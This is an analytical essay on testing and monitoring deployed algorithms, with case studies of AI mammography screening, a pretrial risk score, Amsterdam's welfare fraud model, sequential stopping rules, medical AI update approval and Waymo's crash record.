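The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is one of the best examples of a large trial that an algorithm passed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings.

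The researchers reported results in stages. Sánchez summarises a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that radiologists were missing more cancers, while their reading workload was 44% lower. The analysis of all the women found a clear increase in detection. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of them might never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported those results in January.

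| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The women being screened might have chosen a stricter limit, because a 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, while much of the gain from a lighter workload goes to the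 health service.

The sensitivity figures look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group, so finding harmless cancers would raise it too. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, a difference that may be due to chance. The remaining extra cancers would have been found later or never, and two years of follow-up can't show how many there are of each. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which is somewhat reassuring because in-situ cancers are more often harmless. Still, as Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

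A health service can reasonably adopt the system on this evidence. Women screened with AI did at least about as well on the outcome that mattered most within two years, and the trial tested the software together with the radiologists and the reduced reading rather than on its own.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin began a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use soon after an arrest. It uses the person's age and eight or nine facts about their record and current charge to rate the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or demand cash bail.

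*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to randomise. Court staff calculated the score in every case, but printed it for the judge only if the case number, which prosecutors couldn't influence, ended in an even digit. Judges always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and were free to ignore the recommendation.

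The first year's data covered 1,891 people. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose scores they didn't see and to 705 of the 948 whose scores they did see. Agreement with the recommendations rose from about 70% to 75%, but selective labels make it hard to measure whether the judges made better decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that randomisation solves much of this problem. They count two kinds of error, which are giving a signature bond to someone who then offends and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Only the first can be observed directly. But randomisation means that the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if judges who see the score give signature bonds to more of these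 people, they must demand needless bail from correspondingly fewer.

Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes can serve as an example:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without the score | With the score | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | 1.1 points fewer wrong releases |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | 0.7 points fewer needless bails |

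The combined error rate falls by about 1.7 percentage points, but the standard error is roughly 3.7 points, so the result is consistent with no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their own analysis. The method can show whether the score changed the number of errors the judges made, but not the total.

The researchers used the same data to calculate limits on how well the recommendations would have done without a judge. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges required it in about 25%, and following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The researchers also had Llama 3, an older open language model, decide the cases from the same facts, and its decisions were also too harsh.

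The full trial ran until the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score influenced decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the score group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

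Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, though they aren't certain of either. The score didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in this county, and bail seems to have had little effect on anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would offend or miss court if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction of who would offend couldn't have helped much, because the judge had no effective way to act on it, and no test on past records would have revealed that.

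Dane County's results are also much less encouraging than those of the New York simulation, in which an algorithm cut failures to appear by up to a quarter. The two used different algorithms, and the simulated one made every decision itself. But *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

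The county extended its use of the score four years before the final report came out. A memo by a county manager, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The score turned out to be harmless, but the county couldn't have known that at the time.

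### Two equally good scores for one applicant

A trial can also test whether people's decisions depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Breiman noticed that models can fit the same data about equally well and still disagree. Lee and colleagues used such a disagreement in an experiment at a selective US university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

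During the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Officers didn't know which model had produced the score. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The effect didn't grow consistently when the models disagreed more.

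Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions, but that may be too strong. The 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point in the admission rate. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an extra point would improve their chances by a quarter. The experiment shows that officers don't simply follow the score, but an applicant might still care about an effect too small for it to detect.

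The comparison also cannot show why the effect was small. Officers may have ignored the score, in which case the university gained little from it, or they may have used it while allowing for its imprecision. A third group of applications without any score would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and gave them essays and recommendation letters to read. An office that told its staff to follow the score might get a very different result.

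### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to take almost all the precautions that Robodebt's designers had not. Its algorithm, Smart Check, was meant to help the city decide which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. According to an account of the newspaper *Trouw*'s reporting published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city aimed to protect vulnerable applicants, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias.

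The City of Amsterdam presented much of its case for Smart Check before the model affected any applicants. The city states in its public register of algorithms that Smart Check learned from past cases, used 15 pieces of information, and picked out applications for an employee to examine. It was the same readable type of model as Caruana's pneumonia model. The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents people affected by its welfare policies. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to the use of personal data and the risk of bias, and named inputs that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes in response.

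They also tested for bias directly. An early version unfairly singled out migrants and men, according to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary by a technology speaker. The developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. The city then reported favourable bias results for almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth, and began a live pilot in 2023.

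In the pilot, the bias reappeared, this time against women and Dutch nationals. Reweighting can correct a pattern in old records without correcting it for new applicants, and it can also overcorrect. Old records of welfare investigations are also a poor guide because of selective labels.

Chance could also explain a reversal like this. In a hypothetical pilot with 1,000 honest applicants, half of them women, a model that wrongly flags 10% of both sexes on average will often show a difference between them. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of up to almost four points in either direction would not be unusual. A short pilot can therefore suggest bias where there is none or miss real bias, and the city would need more applicants to distinguish bias from chance.

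The accounts of the pilot differ somewhat. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the results as positive on the measures the city had chosen. The accounts could both be accurate, since a model can do well overall and still treat some groups worse. The city council, which had the final decision, shared many of the Participatieraad's concerns, and the city ended the project.

People who knew the system well had disagreed about it from the start. In the story published by the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of the system, which he thought could make the process more efficient and less biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised the city, saw "very fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using it on real people. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that de Zwart almost fell off his chair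 when he learned that the city planned to assess every application this way.

Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check worked fairly well as a way to decide whether to deploy it, because the city found the problem during the pilot and stopped. Robodebt, by comparison, ran for four years and reached more than 400,000 people. Smart Check is still often described as a failure, and Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair.

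The order of the steps was less good. De Zwart objected to using such a system at all, which is a failure of agnosis. If the council was likely to reject Smart Check on those grounds whatever the pilot found, it should have decided before the city tried the system on real applicants.

### When a trial is wrong or impossible

Under van de Poel's conditions, a trial is hard to justify if a check on paper would be enough, as it would have been for Robodebt. It is also hard to justify if the operator already knows that one group will do worse. Lee and colleagues considered it impermissible to show admissions officers deliberately unfavourable scores. They chose between two equally defensible models, so they gave no one a score they knew to be inferior, although they acknowledge that the design had a real consequence for applicants who happened to get the lower score.

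Some trials would be acceptable but would need too many people. If an algorithm doubled a harm that normally affects one person in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies when randomising caregivers isn't feasible. Operators can also compare outcomes before and after release, but they have to argue that nothing else changed.

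Releasing an algorithm to everybody is an experiment without a control group, which people who object to experimenting on patients or defendants often overlook. Jim Greiner, the law professor who led the Dane County trial, argues in Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science* that judges and lawyers should rely on randomised trials instead of anecdote and personal experience, as medicine learned to do. Suppose the triage score causes 60 more deteriorations per 10,000 patients. If the hospital uses it for all its 50,000 patients, it harms 300 in a year and may never find out. A trial with 7,300 patients in the score group harms about 44 and will probably reveal the problem.

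This is a good argument for a trial over a full release, but the hospital can also choose not to use the score. An operator can't justify exposing 7,300 people to a badly designed algorithm by pointing out that a full release would have exposed 50,000. The model argument and the tests on records still need to make a benefit plausible, and the people in the trial should have some chance of sharing in it.

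Once an operator has decided to release an algorithm widely, it has little excuse for doing so without a comparison. Few organisations can install new software everywhere on the same day. If they randomise the order, the sites still waiting serve as a control group, and every site gets the algorithm in the end. A hospital group that installs its triage score in alphabetical order does the same amount of work but learns much less. Statisticians call the randomised version a stepped-wedge trial, and Sánchez describes one that tested AI for acute stroke care in four specialist centres.

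## Counting errors after release and deciding when to stop

Even a successful trial covers only the people in it. After release, the algorithm makes decisions about new people, often in changed conditions, so the operator has to keep counting its errors. Counting them protects people only if someone acts on the results. Robodebt, for example, kept running despite the tribunal rulings against it.

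A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the operator withdraws or suspends the algorithm. To write one, the operator has to settle four things before release. For a benefits agency whose algorithm decides whose payments to cut, they might be:

| To settle | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| The harm | Cutting the payments of someone who was entitled to them |
| The source of outcomes | Appeals, plus caseworkers' checks of randomly chosen decisions |
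| The limit | Wrongful cuts in 1% of decisions are acceptable, 3% intolerable |
| The person who can stop it | A named official who can suspend the system alone, and whose budget doesn't gain from the cuts |

*High Time for Pathology AI* similarly advises departments to define thresholds for warning and stopping, and to suspend use temporarily if safety is at risk. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for clear ownership and "stop rules" because many institutions have no lasting way to notice when a model gets worse.

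The limit should also depend on what happens after a stop. The agency can keep paying people, so a false alarm costs it money but claimants can still pay their rent. A hospital that switches off its triage score goes back to relying on nurses, who also make errors, so it should account for those errors when it sets its limit.

### A test for wrongful cuts

Suppose the agency wants at most a 5% chance of stopping a system whose true error rate is 1%, and at most a 5% chance of clearing one whose true error rate is 3%. An ordinary statistical test is designed for checking the results once. If officials check every day and stop the system as soon as the results seem bad, each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, is designed for checking the results after every case.

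The test keeps a running ratio of how well a 3% rate explains the results compared with a 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each wrongful cut multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After n checked cases with k wrongful cuts, it is:

L = 3ᵏ × (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The agency stops the system if L reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and clears it if L falls to 1/19. An official could apply the rule with a tally sheet:

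| Wrongful cuts found so far | Stop if they came within | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 cases |
| 1 | – | 200 cases |
| 2 | – | 254 cases |
| 3 | 20 cases | 309 cases |
| 4 | 75 cases | 364 cases |
| 5 | 129 cases | 419 cases |
| 6 | 184 cases | 474 cases |

The average length of the test can be worked out from the logarithm of L. Each wrongful cut adds 1.099 to it, and each correct decision subtracts 0.0204. At a true rate of 3%, the average change per case is 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132. The test ends at +2.94 in 95% of runs and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final value is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0132 gives an average length of about 200 cases, six of them wrongful cuts. This ignores the small amount by which the last case can overshoot the limit.

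The test takes about 290 cases to clear a system with a true error rate of 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the test takes about 370 cases and raises the alarm about 60% of the time, which is reasonable because the agency never said whether 2% was acceptable.

### Ninety days of decisions

If results arrive late, the agency can make far more than six wrongful cuts before the test finds a bad system. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a day and learns whether each was right only after 90 days, when the appeals are over. At an error rate of 3%, it wrongly cuts the payments of 30 people a day, or about 2,700 before the first result arrives. Once results arrive, the test needs only a fifth of one day's worth.

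If p is the rate of wrongful cuts, v the number of decisions a day, D the delay in days, n the number of checked cases the test needs and c the share of decisions the agency checks, the number of people harmed before the alarm is about:

p × (v × D + n/c)

With the agency's numbers, that is 0.03 × (90,000 + 200) = 2,706. It can try to reduce the total in several ways:

| What the agency does | Wrongful cuts before the alarm |
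|---|---|
| Waits 90 days for outcomes on every decision | 2,706 |
| Accepts a 20% risk of a false alarm, which shortens the test to about 100 cases | 2,703 |
| Has caseworkers recheck 30 random decisions a day, each within a week | 410 |
| Makes only 20 decisions a day until the test ends | 60 |

The number of people harmed while the agency learns from outcomes depends almost entirely on how many decisions the algorithm makes and how long errors take to surface. A cleverer test spares only three people. Starting with 20 decisions a day delays the answer from day 91 to about day 100, but spares more than 2,600 people. Rechecking decisions also works well, provided caseworkers can establish from the documents what someone was entitled to without waiting for an appeal.

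When the alarm goes off, the agency will have 90 days of decisions whose outcomes it doesn't know. The stopping rule should cover those decisions too, for example by requiring the agency to restore every payment it cut in that period until a caseworker has reviewed the cut.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period. Banks, for example, learn of card fraud only days or weeks later, when customers report charges they didn't make. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the delays for four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The last column of this table assumes that the study followed each system for 24 months, the longest period it reports.

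| System | Predictions | Delay before the outcome is known | Predictions made during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 1,240,000 | 1–3 days | 5,100 |
| Sepsis | 410,000 | 3–14 days | 7,900 |
| Support for diagnosis | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks | 7,400 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 68,000 | 7–30 days | 2,800 |

The diagnostic system makes about a thirteenth as many predictions as the deterioration system, but it can have more predictions awaiting an outcome. A system that makes few predictions isn't necessarily safe to learn from if its results come slowly.

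### Drift

Wald's test ends once it clears the system, but the error rate can rise later through drift, a change over time in the cases an algorithm receives or in how those cases turn out. The agency can monitor for drift with a CUSUM chart, one of the methods that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists for clinical AI. The chart adds up the same logarithms but resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long run of good decisions can't produce a large negative total that hides later harm.

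With the original limit of 2.94, the chart would give a false alarm every few days. The agency can raise the limit until false alarms occur about once a year. Detecting an increase in the error rate to 3% then takes about 550 checked cases, which is still little more than half a day's results.

Some newer monitors need fewer true outcomes. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes several, including one that supplements true outcomes with artificial ones. That method, from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), tracks the average error since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly to late changes. If the agency's error rate is 1% for 100,000 decisions and then jumps to 3%, the average reaches 2% only after another 100,000 decisions.

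Watching the algorithm's inputs would be much quicker, because the operator sees them at once. This can detect some kinds of drift, such as a rise in benefit applications from people with irregular incomes. But if the government changes the entitlement rules, the same inputs should lead to different decisions, and the operator can't tell this from the inputs. Solozobov simulated both kinds of drift in about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indirect signals detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that altered only the link between inputs and fraud. Fraudsters try to produce the second kind by making stolen-card purchases look like ordinary ones. An operator that watches only inputs can also waste effort on harmless changes.

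Kopanitsa's four systems drifted even though nobody changed the software. In the first six months, the deterioration system's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope of 1 means differences in predicted risk match real ones. At 0.71, when the system gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ only about fivefold. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

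Calibration can also fall because a model is useful, but here the decline was associated far more with missing and late data, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, than with changes in the patients. These gaps in the data often appeared before or alongside the decline. The study covers one organisation and can't prove that the gaps caused the decline, but missing inputs are easy to count and the count is available immediately.

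### Errors the total hides

Suppose 5% of claimants have irregular incomes and the algorithm wrongly cuts 12% of them, but only 0.4% of everyone else. The overall rate of wrongful cuts is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 0.4%, or just under 1%. The system will probably pass the test, even though the rate for claimants with irregular incomes is four times the intolerable rate. If the agency tests that group separately, it needs only about 30 checked cases to find the problem.

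The agency can't test every possible group this way without false alarms. If it runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Small groups also produce large gaps by luck. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to fix a gap, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of relevant cases in the group, and the expected losses from acting or waiting. In the paper's simulations, this method reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone.

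Collecting more data exposes more people to a suspected fault if the algorithm keeps deciding their cases. The agency can instead send the group's cases to caseworkers and record what the algorithm would have decided, so that it gets the data without anyone losing a payment because of the algorithm.

Operators learn of some harms only when the victims report them. If only one in ten wrongful cuts leads to an appeal, a true rate of 3% looks like 0.3%, and an agency that relies on appeals will typically clear the system after about 170 cases. It would take longer to clear a system with a true rate of 1% whose victims all appealed.

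Medical regulators have the same difficulty. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI that changes over time, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because that isn't a reportable event. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Since people rarely report problems with medical devices, the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal, so that finding errors doesn't depend on a patient discovering a missed tumour.

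### What an update does to the record

A live record describes the software version that produced it. After an update, the operator can't simply add new decisions to the old total when applying the 3/n rule, because the update may have introduced a fault. The same problem arises with Waymo's fix to how its cars behave around school buses.

The old record can still be useful if the operator runs the new version on the old cases. Suppose the agency has 90,000 decisions with known outcomes and a wrongful-cut rate of 0.9%. The new version makes mostly the same decisions, but cuts payments in 450 cases where the old one didn't. Even if all 450 cuts were wrong, the new version's rate across the 90,000 cases would be at most 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%. Caseworkers can check the 450 to get an exact figure. The agency still has to argue that future claimants will resemble past ones, and that the update doesn't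 change how claimants or staff behave.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a real comparison of this kind, between two versions of Fibresolve. The paper has authors from the company that makes the software. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, and its second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients they both assessed. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the old one found 34.

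The company had decided beforehand to accept the update if it could rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points. The result was well within that limit, but the limit was generous. If software that detects 41% of cases lost ten points, it would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each version is allowed to detect two percentage points fewer cases than the last, ten approved updates can reduce an 80% detection rate to 60%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this bio-creep, a term from drug development, and reports that it occurred regularly in simulations of simple approval rules.

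Comparing each update with the original version limits the loss, but still allows a manufacturer to lose every improvement made since that version. Unacceptable updates can also pass by chance. If a manufacturer submits one every month and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes within a year is 46%. Feng and colleagues designed rules that control such errors over the whole series of updates, and these rules limited bio-creep without blocking many good updates. However, their guarantees assume a constant population, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such methods lose their protection when the data change over time.

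### Approving updates before they exist

A manufacturer of medical AI in the United States would normally need new authorisation for each significant update. A predetermined change control plan lets it seek approval for future updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner.
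2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Under FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer should test each update against both the original device and the latest version, using data kept separate from training. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it should record the failure and not release the update. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

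The FDA can't examine an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, so it examines the procedure that will produce and test it. Safety engineers argue for changes in a similar way. In their templates for safety cases, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider whether the agreed changes are adequate, whether developers will implement and deploy them correctly, and whether the infrastructure for making changes is sound.

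An argument about procedure is convincing when people can foresee and test a change's effects, which is presumably why the FDA wants the list to be short and specific. The argument is much weaker for an update that alters how doctors use the device, because a test on stored scans can't measure that effect.

Few manufacturers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment.

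Monitoring is also patchy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals do more, but *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. Even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019, increased its focus on monitoring them only recently, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026).

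Developers have begun to use language models as judges that help choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI raises the question of how to evaluate an automated supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence an update needs if a judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that the manufacturer evaluate each such update clinically and independently of the judge. That seems a sensible minimum, because a judge with the same weaknesses as the model will approve the errors they share.

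## Driverless cars as a worked case

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses both kinds of argument for the same system. Before releasing each version of its software, it argues that the version is safe, and afterwards it publishes crash figures. Its cars make decisions that affect the safety of everyone on the street, not only the passengers who chose to ride in them.

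### The decision before release

Waymo judges each release by 12 criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe from inside the company. Six of them show the range:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, by probability and worst plausible harm |
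| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with how an alert, sober driver would do |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Rules of the road | Test scenarios for each rule, and expected rates of violations |
| High-severity risk | Situations that could injure someone badly, and how often staff still discover new ones |
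| Field safety | Problems on the road, with the option of suspending all or part of the service |

The other six cover cybersecurity, checks against written requirements, blocked traffic, people outside cars, software bugs and the tracking of unresolved risks.

Only some of the evidence in a safety case is model reasoning in the strict sense. Engineers reason from the design when they analyse hazards, but a simulation is closer to a test on past records. In one such test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The safety case has to combine these different kinds of evidence.

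The employees responsible for each method propose targets and report the results. A committee of senior staff then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board has no formula for combining the 12 results. It can approve a release with limits, such as starting with part of the fleet or capping the miles in each city.

A separate team writes the safety case and challenges the process, but its members work for Waymo too. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can learn that Waymo has a target for traffic violations, but not how many violations it would accept.

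Waymo explains on its safety data page that it uses this process to decide whether a version is "safe enough" before release, and later uses the crash record to validate that decision. That order makes sense because a new version has no crash record. Having fewer crashes than human drivers also doesn't show that the remaining risk is reasonable, especially if the company could easily reduce it.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

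By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer serious crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply three serious crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
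|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

A count of three could owe a lot to luck. Suppose that cars this safe would have μ serious crashes on average over this distance. The chance of three or fewer is then:

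e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)

The chance of three or fewer crashes falls to 2.5% when μ rises to 8.77, and the chance of three or more falls to 2.5% when μ drops to 0.62. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or from 1% to 15% of the 58 expected. If the 58 is right, Waymo's cars have between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

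The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

The results for single cities are much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

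### Where the 58 comes from

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles involved in crashes on ordinary streets and divides by the miles people drove there. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. For injury crashes, it also allows for the 32% that people never report. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

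Each step involves a choice. Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction in those crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for serious crashes.

The comparison omits freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so its good record doesn't show how safe its cars are there. Some of the cars' faults have appeared near freeways. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

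It also doesn't report deaths separately. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the company says it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing its current drivers would reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful, sober friend would need a benchmark of careful, sober drivers, but nobody has good data on how many miles sober people drive. If sober drivers would have had a third fewer serious crashes, the expected number would be 39 instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be 92% fewer.

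The total also combines many versions of the software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats this as a problem for insurers because each release may change the risk abruptly. Jang estimates that an insurer pricing coverage in one of four Waymo cities should give that city's own crash record a weight of only 12% to 46% and rely on experience elsewhere for the rest.

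### Outside checks

The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had to send to the federal regulator about crashes from 2021 to 2024. Many of the crashes were too trivial for a human driver to report, such as a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one.

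By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

San Francisco is where the two analyses differ most. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. The human benchmarks explain much of the difference:

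| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported injuries accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high without that allowance. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the busiest streets, where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but it strongly affects the result because more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes come from San Francisco. If the benchmark for serious crashes there were also more than three times too high, the expected total would fall to about 35. Waymo's three crashes would still be a 91%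 reduction.

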